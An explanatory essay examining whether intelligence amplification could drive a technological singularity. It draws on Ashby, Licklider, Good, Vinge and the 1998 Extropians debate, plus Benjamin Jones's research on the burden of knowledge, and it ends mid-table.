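# Intelligence amplification as a route to a technological singularity: could better tools for learning and thinking sustain acceleration?

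## What do intelligence amplification and the technological singularity mean?

Intelligence amplification (IA) means using tools, methods or interfaces to improve people's ability to think, learn and solve problems, while a human remains part of the thinking system. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) used "technological singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and older ways of predicting the future fail. Most writing on the subject assumes that this intelligence will be artificial intelligence (AI), a machine that does its own thinking. Vinge held that people joined to computers and networks might also reach a singularity, perhaps more easily.

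Intelligence can be amplified in three ways. The first is through tools outside the head, such as writing, library catalogues, search engines and spreadsheets. The second is through training, when better teaching or study methods leave a person able to do more without tools. The third is through changes to the brain itself, using drugs, genetic change or a direct link to a machine. Writers on the subject have long grouped these together. *Intelligence augmentation*, a researcher's notebook page from 1994, puts memory, early schooling, machines and genetic tampering in a single list, with the remark that drugs "don't seem to work (yet)".

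A rough way to tell a tool from training is to take the equipment away and see what ability remains. A student loses the benefit of a calculator when its battery dies but keeps a learned skill such as estimating. Tutoring software can be both, since it is a tool during the lesson and whatever the pupil still knows a month later is training. Most of the gains so far have come from tools. Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, judged that external hardware and software already give people abilities that in many respects far exceed those of an unaided brain. In *Converging Cognitive Enhancements*, they attributed part of the gains to the way people organise themselves, through institutions such as peer review and markets.

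### Ashby's amplifier and Licklider's partnership

The phrase "intelligence amplification" goes back to the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) noted that intelligence tests found few adults with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200, so he saw little point in looking for a genius like Archimedes to solve economic problems. He compared this to the position of the Romans, who could have tried to breed stronger slaves, but it was the steam engine that later let a man direct power he did not supply. A workman in the 1950s had about a thousand horsepower available, roughly ten thousand times the tenth of a horsepower from his own muscles. Ashby applied the same ratio to an ordinary IQ of 100 and suggested an IQ of a million for a "brain-worker" with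 an equivalent machine.

The figure of a million is rhetorical, since IQ ranks people against each other and multiplying it means very little, but the mechanism behind it is definite. Ashby took intelligence to be the power of appropriate selection. Possible answers are easy to generate. He calculated that if we read the left and right turns of colliding air molecules as binary digits, a cubic centimetre of air produces any given 13-symbol equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. It produces every wrong equation of that length just as often, so a mathematician's talent lies in rejecting the wrong ones.

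To amplify intelligence, then, is to amplify selection, and Ashby's method was to select in two stages. Suppose he wants a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green settles one yes-or-no question, which information theory counts as one bit. His secretary then picks Green's number out of a directory of 50,000, a choice worth 15.6 bits because 2 to the power of 15.6 is about 50,000. His one-bit decision has therefore led to a 15.6-bit selection. *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby's textbook of the same year, gives the example of a water bath. Someone who corrects its temperature by hand a hundred times a day, each time choosing between up and down, makes 36,500 one-bit choices in a year. If designing a thermostat to do this takes 1,000 bits of selection, the thermostat provides about 36 times that amount in a year.

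None of this creates selection from nothing. Ashby compared the user to a crane driver, who can think of himself as lifting the load although the energy comes from the fuel. In the plumber example, the secretary and the directory did most of the choosing, and Ashby was no cleverer after the call than before it. This kind of amplification belongs to the whole arrangement and lasts only as long as the arrangement does.

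Ashby's full design coupled a problem to a device that would stop only when a stated condition held. Random variation would move the device from one state to another until it reached one that met the condition. His homeostat worked this way on a small scale, searching through about 300,000 random settings until four needles stood at the centre. With a thousand unknowns, each having a hundred possible values, a machine that tried every combination would never finish. If it could settle each unknown separately, it would need only 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day at one per second. How much an amplifier helps therefore depends heavily on whether the problem can be divided into parts that can be solved separately.

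The designer has nothing more to do once he has stated the condition. Krippendorff follows Ashby in his dictionary entry *Intelligence Amplification*, so his example is a chess program that examines more moves than its programmer could, remembers its successes and failures, and comes to choose better than the programmer. Most people would now call that AI. The modern sense of IA is narrower and keeps the person at work throughout. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider is a better forerunner of that sense.

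In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) imagined a close partnership in which people would set goals, frame hypotheses, choose criteria and judge the results. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, plot graphs and do the clerical work between decisions. He wanted this partly because many problems are hard to formulate in advance, but a person can work through them by trial and error if a computer finds the flaws quickly and accurately.

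Licklider's evidence that it would help came from a record he kept in the spring and summer of 1957 of what he did in the hours he regarded as work. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, through searching, calculating, plotting, and teaching an assistant how to plot. Once he had to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech through noise, and no two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. He needed several hours to put the figures into a common form, and then a few seconds to read off the answer. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he had been choosing problems largely by whether the clerical work was feasible.

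Licklider recorded only his own work, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. On his figures, a machine that halved his preparation time would have let him do about three quarters more thinking in the same hours. A machine that eliminated preparation would have let him do nearly seven times as much, which is the limit because no preparation would be left to remove. Some of that 85 per cent was spent learning things he needed to know, which is harder to hand over to a machine than plotting. Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever, and he conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had put militarily significant machine thinking at about 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though Licklider added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

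### Three things called a singularity

In its loose sense, "singularity" refers only to technology that changes faster and faster. In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about "ever accelerating progress" that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. A singularity as Ulam described it would not require superhuman intelligence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the word in much the same way in July 2026, when he announced that the singularity had arrived and described it as part of one exponential curve with no single tipping point.

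The intelligence explosion is a more specific idea from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. The version usually quoted is from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in which Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the twentieth century ended, but no one did.

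In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) explains the step that the argument for a singularity depends on. If humans build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design a better machine than any that humans can design. Since humans designed the first machine, it can design one better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. Chalmers points out that this assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems and that no war, decision to stop or other obstacle prevents each machine from using its abilities.

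An intelligence explosion also depends on the size of the gains. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. For it to keep going, each improvement must trigger on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If each triggers 1.1 on average, the chain grows without limit, but if each triggers 0.9, it dies out after about ten improvements in all. The ability to make a better successor is therefore not enough for an explosion if each step makes the next one harder.

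Vinge's singularity requires minds smarter than any human's. He supposed that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, but wrote that for himself "the superhumanity is the essence". A chess player who could predict every move of a stronger player would be as strong himself, and for a similar reason we would have to discard our models of the future once smarter minds were making the discoveries. Without such minds, Vinge expected technology to produce more wealth than people could properly absorb. Good's intelligence explosion could lead to a singularity in this sense, and Vinge thought the event would involve an intellectual runaway, but superhuman minds could arrive without one. A mind somewhat better than any human's might find it very hard to improve itself further. Technology might also accelerate for a long time with ordinary people in charge.

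Good wrote about machines, but the loop does not strictly need them. In Yudkowsky's illustration, people with brain-computer interfaces use their improved minds to design the next interface. The engineer Douglas Engelbart had proposed in the 1960s that builders of thinking tools should use those tools to build better ones. These loops differ from the machine version in how long each turn takes. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a recent analysis of the machine case, separates feedback through software, chip technology and chip production. It predicts that software will have the shortest lag, because training a new AI model takes less time than building a factory. When the loop runs through people, the lag is the time it takes to teach them.

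### Steady growth and acceleration

Here, acceleration means that the growth rate itself rises, so that each doubling comes sooner than the last. Exponential growth is often mistaken for acceleration. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year doubles about every 35 years, so if it starts at 100, it reaches about 200 in year 35, 400 in year 70 and 800 in year 105. Its line on an ordinary graph gets steeper because 2 per cent of 800 is a bigger addition than 2 per cent of 100, but this is steady growth because the rate never changes. By this definition, much of what people call accelerating technology, including anything with a fixed doubling time, is growing steadily, though perhaps very fast.

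Suppose instead that each doubling takes four fifths as long as the one before. The doublings then take 35 years, 28, 22.4 and about 18, so output is 16 times its starting level by year 103, compared with just under eight times in the steady economy. The gap is modest for a century but then grows without limit, because the infinite series of doublings fits into 175 years. Yudkowsky's early argument about computing speed, which Chalmers quotes, has the same form with smaller numbers. In it, computers double in speed for every two years of design work. If the designers are programs running on those computers, the second doubling takes one calendar year, the third six months and the fourth three, and the whole series ends within four years. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and notes that physics would stop it at some point.

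Acceleration need not end in a date like that. If successive doublings took 35 years, then 35/2, 35/3, 35/4 and so on, growth would speed up forever without becoming infinite in a finite time. Acceleration can therefore occur without a singularity in the mathematical sense and, as in von Neumann's remark, without a superhuman mind.

Amplified people cannot speed up in the way a speed explosion requires, because a better computer does not make its user's neurons fire faster. They have to gain by learning more quickly, finding the right information sooner, or handing more of the work to their tools. Simple growth models assume that the growth rate is proportional to the amount of useful research people do. Under that assumption, a tool that made every researcher 50 per cent more productive would raise growth from 2 to 3 per cent a year and cut the doubling time from 35 years to a little over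 23. Growth would then stay at the new rate. For the doubling time to keep falling, further productivity gains would have to follow for as long as the acceleration was to last.

That assumes everything else stays constant, which it may not. Each generation of researchers may have more to learn before it can add anything, a problem the economist Benjamin Jones named the burden of knowledge. If so, research productivity falls a little every year unless something offsets the decline. If it falls by 1 per cent a year, better teaching and better tools must raise it by 1 per cent a year just to keep growth at its old 2 per cent. For growth to keep accelerating, they must deliver that 1 per cent plus a further gain every year, indefinitely.

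## How did Vernor Vinge argue that amplified humans could bring a singularity?

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, asked what kinds of superhuman mind technology might produce and what would happen once one existed. He did not try to calculate how much better tools would have to get each year to keep growth accelerating. He gave the essay as a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, and the *Whole Earth Review* published a slightly changed version that winter. It lists four routes: computers might become awake and superhumanly intelligent; large networks, together with their users, might do the same; interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users could reasonably count as superhuman; and biologists might improve the human brain directly. He used the term intelligence amplification (IA) for the network and interface routes, and thought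 most of the engineers developing IA did not recognise that they were doing so.

His argument for this route comes down to four premises:

1. Every improvement in people's ability to find information and pass it on is, in some sense, an increase over natural intelligence.
2. Such improvements can add up until a person, a team or a network is superhumanly intelligent.
3. Building on human beings is easier than building a mind from nothing.
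4. Superhuman intelligence speeds up progress, including the work of creating its own successors, so each successor arrives sooner than the last.

One of the essay's four sections covers this route, but it mostly describes projects to try. Vinge says little about how their gains would add up to superhuman intelligence, so readers have to fill in much of the argument.

### Is better access to information the same as intelligence?

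Vinge's example was a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation. He thought the two together could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test, even without a network connection. That may well have been true in 1993, but full marks only place the pair somewhere above the top of the scale. A child with a calculator can also get full marks in arithmetic, but still has to know which calculation a problem calls for.

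Better access to information helps most when searching slows people's work, as it did for Licklider, who spent 85 per cent of his thinking time getting ready to think. It helps much less when understanding is the slow part. Suppose a biologist needs a theorem from a branch of mathematics she has never studied. A search engine may cut the time it takes her to find the proof from two days to ten seconds, but if she then needs two years of study to follow it, she has saved less than 0.3 per cent of the total time.

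Ashby defined intelligence as the power of appropriate selection. A search engine does much of this selection for its user by discarding millions of documents and returning ten. The user must still judge whether one of the ten is correct and relevant to the problem, which depends on what she already knows. The phrase "in some sense" therefore covers a wide range. Better access comes close to greater intelligence for a trained person with a well-defined question, but it may add very little for a novice.

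### Where does the threshold lie?

Even real gains in access to information must add up to something different in kind, and Vinge gave no test for when they have. He did distinguish weak superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, from strong superhumanity, which he found hard to describe. To illustrate the difference, he asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed and consider whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. A faster library seems closest to the weak form, though a more modest gain, because the reader thinks the same kinds of thoughts with fewer interruptions.

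Vinge proposed that greater bandwidth would make beings strongly superhuman. He expected such beings to communicate far faster than speech and writing allow, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. On this account, strong superhumanity depends mainly on building up connection among people or between people and machines, through channels that nobody had in 1993.

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. The debate continued publicly for two weeks that September on the Extropians list, an email forum for people with high hopes for technology. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) is a digest of fifteen selected posts from that debate.

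One of the posters, Damien Sullivan, argued that we had already crossed the threshold. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, yet companies make both. A chief executive is an ordinary human who bases decisions on more preparatory work than any one mind could do. Markets assemble enormous organisations for a purpose, such as the war economy of the 1940s or the Moon programme, and dissolve them afterwards. Sullivan concluded that, in terms of superhuman accomplishments, the singularity has happened or is happening, through language, money, writing and law. He thought direct links between brains would transform individual lives, but that above the individual level they would bring a more efficient version of the process the West already had, with lower training costs, for example.

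This is a problem for the premise that amplification accumulates. If Sullivan is right about firms, superhuman intelligence has existed for a long time without causing runaway acceleration, and economists still measure its effects in ordinary percentages. If he is wrong, the threshold for it must be higher than any existing organisation has reached, and nobody in the debate offered a way to tell how much higher.

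In his answers to the commentators, Vinge described a superhuman whose self-aware part might be no deeper than a human intellect. Beneath it, vast machinery would coordinate and correlate information outside its awareness, and the results would feel like extraordinarily good "intuition". He still leaned towards thinking superhumans unknowable, but over five or ten years he had come to find this tamer picture increasingly plausible. He also attached a 1996 essay of his that took the business corporation as one model for post-human life, because a corporation can grow, shrink and fail while its knowledge passes to others. An amplified person might be similar, with human judgement at the top and machinery underneath. How well such a person does then depends on whether their judgement is good enough to handle what the machinery produces.

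Another poster, Mike Lorrey, argued that people undergoing amplification would never reach a threshold, because their ability to see ahead would grow along with their other abilities. To them, the singularity would be like a horizon that recedes as they approach it. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would see it that way, but he kept his own term. He wrote that a child is in a sense an enhanced embryo, but that the change is so large that "horizon" seemed the wrong image for it.

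### What Vinge wanted people to build

Several of Vinge's proposals pair one person with one machine. He suggested bringing human intuition to problems that engineers normally leave entirely to computers, such as hill-climbing, a search that keeps taking whichever small step improves the result. Nobody can picture a problem with hundreds of variables, so he wanted displays and controls that would let a person guide the search. He thought the decision-support programs of the time behaved too much like oracles, and he wanted users to guide the programs as much as the programs informed them. In art, he admired the work of Karl Sims, whose software bred variations on an image while a person chose which ones to keep.

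Vinge also proposed letting human-computer teams into chess tournaments, to find out whether a person using a strong program could play better than the program alone. Players later formed such teams, but programs eventually became so strong that a human partner adds little. He also suggested giving people access to computers and networks when they are away from a desk, and noted that many companies were already working on this for commercial reasons.

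Vinge also proposed ways to amplify groups. He thought local networks could make a team more effective than its members, and he wanted designers to treat the team as a "combination organism" with something like its own rules of order. Software might keep a meeting on its subject, separate members' expertise from their egos, and make shared records easier to use than they are in a committee. The largest group he considered was the internet, which he thought was vastly underestimated and advancing faster than anything else on his list.

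Vinge's most speculative proposals involved connecting computers directly to the body. He thought a low-speed link to the brain was feasible, partly because the brain can learn to use a connection that surgeons have not placed precisely. Even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who otherwise have to work through menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but researchers would have to know the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. Adding a new high-speed path to an adult brain looked even harder, so he proposed experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow around the connection. He expected these experiments to produce no gain in intelligence for years.

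Vinge's list includes nothing about teaching. Almost every item improves what an already trained person or team can do, and none would shorten the years of training. Groupware partly gets around this, since a team can pool what its members know without each of them learning all of it. Only the embryo experiments would change how a mind develops.

### Is it easier to start from humans?

Vinge called IA "a much easier road" to superhumanity than pure AI because, he wrote, the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. People already have eyesight, language, common sense and wishes of their own, while AI builders would have to figure out what people really are and then build machines that are all of that. He offered two precedents from biology, which he acknowledged were conjectural. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life as we know it began as an adjunct to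 a more primitive life based on growing crystals, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that cooperation between organisms is a great driving force in evolution. The first precedent is only partly reassuring, since in Cairns-Smith's account the newer form of life eventually replaced its host.

Intelligence amplification's head start is a real advantage, but it has little bearing on how far or how fast progress goes afterwards. A person who joins herself to a machine still needs a long education before a working life of a few decades, whereas engineers can copy a program or run it on more hardware. By the time of his talk to an AI conference, Vinge (2010) had written in his own notes that the human side of any network is limited to a few billion people, however good the network is, while the machine side has much more room to grow.

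The comparison also assumed that AI builders would need to understand the human mind before they could match it. They have since made a lot of progress without that understanding, by training large networks on human writing. So IA may well have been the easier way to get somewhat past an unaided person, and in that sense it happened first, but that doesn't mean it is the easier way to keep increasing intelligence.

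### Would superhuman intelligence speed up progress?

Vinge expected a runaway by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which depends on real animals living or dying. Humans can simulate possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge thought that devices that run such simulations even faster would put the new era as far beyond the human past as humans are beyond other animals.

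Hanson (1998) opened this part of the argument with *Singularity*, a message to the Extropians list. He took the analogy to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. He raised two objections, measuring progress by growth in world output. First, growth rates rose greatly over the hundred thousand years up to about 1900, though human brains, the processors of that period, never got faster. Second, computer processors sped up greatly during the twentieth century without much increase in growth.

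The long rise in growth does little to weaken the case for IA. Brains stayed the same while people acquired farming, writing, trade and larger populations to exchange ideas with, and much of that is amplification in Vinge's broad sense. The twentieth century is harder to reconcile with his argument, because computers are the amplifiers he was counting on.

Hal Finney, a programmer, replied to Hanson on the list that primitive simulation tools might make no visible difference until they pass some threshold, and that in 1998 the world's computer power might still have been too small beside its total brainpower. If computer power kept growing, Finney thought it would dominate the total within a few decades, which would put the real test at about the present. Hanson accepted this for the sake of argument. If growth followed total computer power, he said, output might double every two years, or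 grow about 41 per cent a year, and he was not sure that even this was fast enough to be Vinge's scenario. A tenth of that increase would still be a large acceleration, but it would fall far short of what Vinge described.

Sullivan's example of amplified people already building their own amplifiers was chip design, where engineers use one chip to lay out and simulate a faster one, then use that one to design the next. He doubted that anyone could have built the chips of 1998 without their predecessors, or at least not in two years. He did not see why the next round should be "explosive, as opposed to exponential". The record supported him, and Vinge himself had described hardware progress as an amazingly steady curve and based his forecast on it. Decades of using chips to design better chips had maintained the pace of progress as design became harder, but had not increased it.

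Hanson made a similar point about adding more minds, in reply to Yudkowsky's argument about ever-faster programmers. He said the world's population had tripled since 1930, but hardware doubling times had not shortened to match. If twice as many people took up computer research next year, he doubted anyone would expect the doubling time to halve. He asked whether anybody had figures on this, and none of the selected posts provided them. The objection is still strong, because the fourth premise requires extra intelligence to speed up progress by more than the increasing difficulty of each step slows it down.

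Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity*, another message in the same exchange, also called intelligence enhancement a "Slow Horizon". Each round has two stages, because technology improves minds and those minds then improve the technology. The surgical methods he had in mind needed years of lead time and had to begin in infancy to be fully effective. If a round takes 25 years, from operating on an infant to having an adult engineer, the 37 years between Vinge's essay and 2030 allow about one and a half rounds. Yudkowsky expected the singularity to come from AI, whose loop has a single stage. He added that slowness makes enhancement good material for stories, and much of Vinge's own fiction had used it. Finney recalled that in the novel *Marooned in Realtime* humanity vanishes after technology akin to telepathy binds people into a group mind.

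Yudkowsky's objection applies most strongly to surgery. Software for adults can improve every few months, and its users need only weeks to learn it, so a loop through ordinary tools could run much faster than one through surgery, though each cycle would probably change the person less.

### How soon, and how likely?

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising it within thirty years.

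Vinge based his dates on trends in hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of a brain between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought single neurons might compute far more than people believed, which could leave the computers of the time short by a factor of ten billion. These figures all concern a machine that equals a brain by itself. A person with a computer already has a brain, so the forecast gives no separate reason to expect superhuman people by 2030.

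Vinge did not always keep the AI and IA routes apart. He allowed that there might be no singularity if neurons turned out to be far more powerful than generally believed, or if philosophical arguments against machine minds were correct. Hardware performance would then level off early in the new century, because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvement. But amplified engineers might be able to do that work without a machine mind. If IA is an independent route, the failure of AI should not close it, so the passage suggests that in 1993 Vinge was still relying on AI more than his section on IA implies.

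Vinge wrote that if no superhuman minds appeared, progress would amount to "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In 1998 Finney imagined something similar, with labs producing new ideas far faster than society could adopt them, and some people racing ahead while others hung back. Hanson replied that growth had long been like this, because there had always been many more ideas than anyone could carry out and people could absorb change only so fast. On that view, the useful tools are those that help people learn and adopt what already exists, since a tool that only produces more inventions adds to the glut.

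When questioned, Vinge narrowed his claim to two points. In *Singularity*, a message to the list, Vinge (1998) wrote that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that this would bring forms of progress less understandable than those of the past. He agreed that IA might be slow to develop, but thought that once it happened it might be explosive, and that it could take everyone by surprise by emerging from research that had not seemed relevant.

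He then ranked the outcomes by likelihood, though he remarked that it was foolish to bet. He put first a very hard takeoff, meaning an abrupt transition, from "fine-grained" distributed systems, which are huge numbers of small networked processors. Second was no singularity, because people never get beyond ordinary software engineering and fail to manage complexity. IA came third, tied with "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's name for humanity and its technology as a single organism. IA ranked low even though he had called it a much easier route five years earlier, but an easier route can still be less likely to bring a singularity if a harder one is faster.

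The runner-up on that list threatens IA as well as AI, since amplifiers are largely software. Vinge half-jokingly stated it as "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", in which the best possible effectiveness of a software system rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. If a thousandfold gain in hardware added ten units of usefulness, the next thousandfold gain would add only ten more, so hardware that doubled on schedule would produce tools that improved by the same small amount each time. He did not claim the rule was true. He suggested watching for the rise of non-deterministic, biological methods in large systems as a sign that a singularity was approaching, and today's trained neural networks fit that description fairly well.

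At the end of the debate, a frustrated Hanson complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come when superhumans did. He also complained that Vinge held dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast those changes would come but was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them. The complaint about speed is fair, because Vinge's case for a fast transition still rested on the analogy with the rise of humans. Vinge also said that a slow transition would be much safer and that he hoped for one.

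### Would amplified humans be safer?

Vinge had hoped that thinking about IA would turn up clearly safer ways to a singularity, since people would take part in the change, but he was disappointed. Amplifying individuals, he wrote, "creates a rather sinister elite". Humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, and he thought a being designed from scratch might turn out more benign. He already saw a milder version of this elite in ordinary automation. Programs for symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design were removing the drudgery from technical jobs, which left truly productive work to a smaller and smaller part of humanity.

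Vinge (2005) returned to the problem in a talk at the Accelerating Change conference, where he made IA part of a strategy for a soft takeoff, a transition that takes years. He doubted that governments could ban whole lines of research. IA might not slow the transition, but it could help researchers keep up as events approached the runaway, so that someone could still think about them and exercise some control. His friend Mike Gannis objected that people carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" in their brains. Vinge accepted the objection and offered two ways to soften it. He said that public research on IA should be strongly encouraged, because governments cannot be stopped from doing secret military research on it, and that as many people as possible should benefit from the results. He argued that humanity as a whole is already a greater-than-human source of wisdom.

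Both remedies deal with who gets amplified. Neither removes the baggage, though if many people share an ability, they have some means of resisting a dangerous few. Vinge's remark about humanity's wisdom also brings him close to Sullivan's 1998 position, but Vinge saw a resource that technology could draw on a little at a time.

In 2008 Vinge wrote "Signs of the Singularity" for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. According to Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, he set out five scenarios and thought any of them could happen by 2030. They were AI, IA through human-computer interfaces, biomedical improvement of the brain, the internet together with its users, and "Digital Gaia", a superhuman network of embedded microprocessors. He also described a possible hard takeoff, in which a research group exploring variations on its general theory gets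 an experiment right and the result transforms the world within hours. He pointed to the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm. IA has no obvious equivalent, because people can't complete an education or recover from surgery within hours.

In an interview from March of that year, which Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* after Vinge's death, Vinge still defined the singularity by the creation of entities smarter than humans. He also kept to his dates, and Boing Boing's *Vernor Vinge predicts singularity by 2030* (2009) reported him repeating that he would be surprised if it had not happened by 2030. He now also described humankind as perhaps "the only animal that has figured out how to outsource its cognition". Outsourcing differs from joining a person to a machine, since the person who outsources a task need not get better at it.

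Vinge was most guarded about IA in his 2010 talk. He noted that many enthusiasts find it a safe and comforting path because they think people who are getting smarter could find their way through the singularity as they had through past technological change. Vinge thought extreme IA would not be especially safe if it came abruptly, because humans are naturally bloody-minded, though it could also come gradually. He passed on the novelist David Brin's suggestion that the computer parts might form a new outer layer of the brain, supplying processing power while the organic part did what humans are good at, wanting things and setting goals. In the long run, though, he thought biological life "doesn't have legs". He now hoped that IA and networks of people would let something like humanity guide the later stages.

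Vinge thought that because humans and their near-term enhancements came first, they could keep up with the early events and perhaps influence them. For the period after that, he suggested more modestly that even superhuman machines should be glad to have ordinary people around as an all-purpose backup, since disasters can happen to any kind of being.

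## Why might growing knowledge and specialisation slow discovery?

The burden of knowledge makes it harder for amplified people to keep up with the early stages of a singularity, as Vinge hoped they could. A machine can change owners in a day, whereas every new researcher is born knowing nothing and learns at a limited speed. Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Benjamin Jones, the economist who named the burden, added that a person has to climb up there first, and that the climb gets harder as knowledge grows.

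People can respond to growing knowledge by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by learning a narrower slice of their subject, which leaves them more dependent on others. *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2008) illustrates the second response with the invention of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and he may have been the only person in the world who could. The paper, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2009, tests its argument on patent records and builds a model of economic growth around it.

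### Later starts, narrower inventors and bigger teams

Jones worked mainly with the 2.1 million US patents granted from 1975 to 1999, which name their inventors and the earlier patents they cite but do not give birth dates. He wrote a program that looked up inventors by name and postal code on AnyBirthday.com, a website built from public records, and it found a unique match for 56,281 of the 224,152 inventors he could search for. These inventors are not a random sample, because the patent office published a postal code only when an inventor had not yet assigned the rights to an employer. Everyone in the group had therefore worked independently at least once. Jones found that they assigned their other patents to companies about as often as American inventors generally did, which makes the problem less serious but does not remove it.

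To avoid counting experienced inventors as new ones, Jones included only people who first appeared in the patent records after 1985 and between the ages of 25 and 35. Their average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade, with increases in 29 of 36 technological categories. Jones treated this age as a sign of when training ends, because the gaps between an inventor's successive patents were short and did not lengthen over time.

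He measured specialisation by how often an inventor switched technological fields between one patent and the next. He included only inventors who worked alone, since a member of a team can move into a new field by joining colleagues who already know it. He compared only patents filed within three years of each other, because inventors near the end of the records would otherwise have had less time to switch. The probability of switching fell by about 6 per cent per decade in relative terms. Over the whole period, the average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it rose in all 36 categories.

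Jones also compared fields at the same point in time. To estimate roughly how much knowledge a patent built on, he counted the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on back to 1975. Where this citation tree was larger, teams were bigger and solo inventors switched fields less. For example, drug patents had an average of 2.91 inventors, while amusement devices had 1.41. But age at first invention hardly varied. It averaged about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories, and even a much larger citation tree was associated with an increase of at most a tenth of a year. Limiting the sample to people aged 25 to 35 somewhat reduces the differences between the averages, though Jones got the same result with other age limits.

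### Great achievements come later in life

Most patents are minor, and the burden of knowledge might not matter much if it delayed only ordinary inventors. Jones (2005), in *Age and Great Invention*, studied the research behind Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics, and the major inventions listed in almanacs of technology. The average age at which people made these advances rose by about six years over the twentieth century, or by his estimate about eight years after allowing for changes in the mix of fields and countries. The two lists shared only 7 per cent of their names, yet had nearly the same spread of ages. Only 7 per cent of the whole group had made a major contribution by 26, the age at which Paul Dirac and Albert Einstein both did.

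An ageing population could produce the same trend, because more 50-year-olds are now available to win prizes. Jones first compared the winners with athletes, who do not have to learn more each generation to play by the same rules. The ages of baseball's most valuable players and of record-breakers in track and field showed no upward trend. This is weak evidence against the ageing explanation, because nobody in the sample broke a record or won the baseball award after 40, so a larger number of older people would not have raised the athletes' ages.

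He therefore estimated people's productivity at each age, adjusting for the number of people of that age. The results suggested that great innovators began producing major ideas at about 23 at the start of the century and at about 31 at the end. They did not make up for the later start by being more productive after early middle age. Part of the delay was due to people earning their doctorates later.

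As a rough estimate, if creative careers ended at 60, the later start would have shortened them from 37 years to 29 over a century, a loss of a little over a fifth, or about a quarter of 1 per cent a year. Jones noted that the loss is larger if people have their best ideas when young. Even so, shorter careers alone seem to slow progress only mildly, so a strong version of the burden argument has to rely mostly on the effects of narrower expertise.

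### Why people study more and still master less

People start innovating later as knowledge grows over time, but they do not start later in fields that have more of it. Jones built his model to explain this odd pair of facts. In it, each person chooses between ordinary wage work and innovation, and innovators also choose a field and how much of it to learn.

Let D be the depth of a field, meaning the amount of knowledge that underlies it, and let b be an innovator's breadth, the share of that knowledge she masters. She has to learn b × D, and this costs her

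E = (b × D)^e

where the exponent e sets how steeply the cost climbs. If e is 2, learning twice as much costs four times as much. Depth increases with technology, so when the productivity of the economy rises by 1 per cent, D rises by d per cent. Breadth is worth paying for because someone who knows more facts, theories and methods has more of them to combine. An innovator with 1 per cent more breadth has s per cent more ideas.

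She keeps learning until a little more breadth would cost as much as it brings in. Another 1 per cent of breadth adds s per cent to her lifetime earnings and e per cent to the cost of her study, so she stops when study costs a share s/e of those earnings. Jones assumes that s is smaller than e, because otherwise she would never have a reason to stop. The share is the same for every generation, so spending on study doubles when incomes double.

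Breadth then depends on whether this extra study adds knowledge as fast as the field grows. One per cent more study adds 1/e per cent more knowledge, while the field has become d per cent deeper. If d is greater than 1/e, each generation studies more than the last but masters a smaller share of the field. The table follows this process with d set at 1 and e at 2, chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and starts with an innovator who knows her whole field.

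| Productivity | Depth of the field | Spending on study | Knowledge learned | Breadth | People needed to cover the field |
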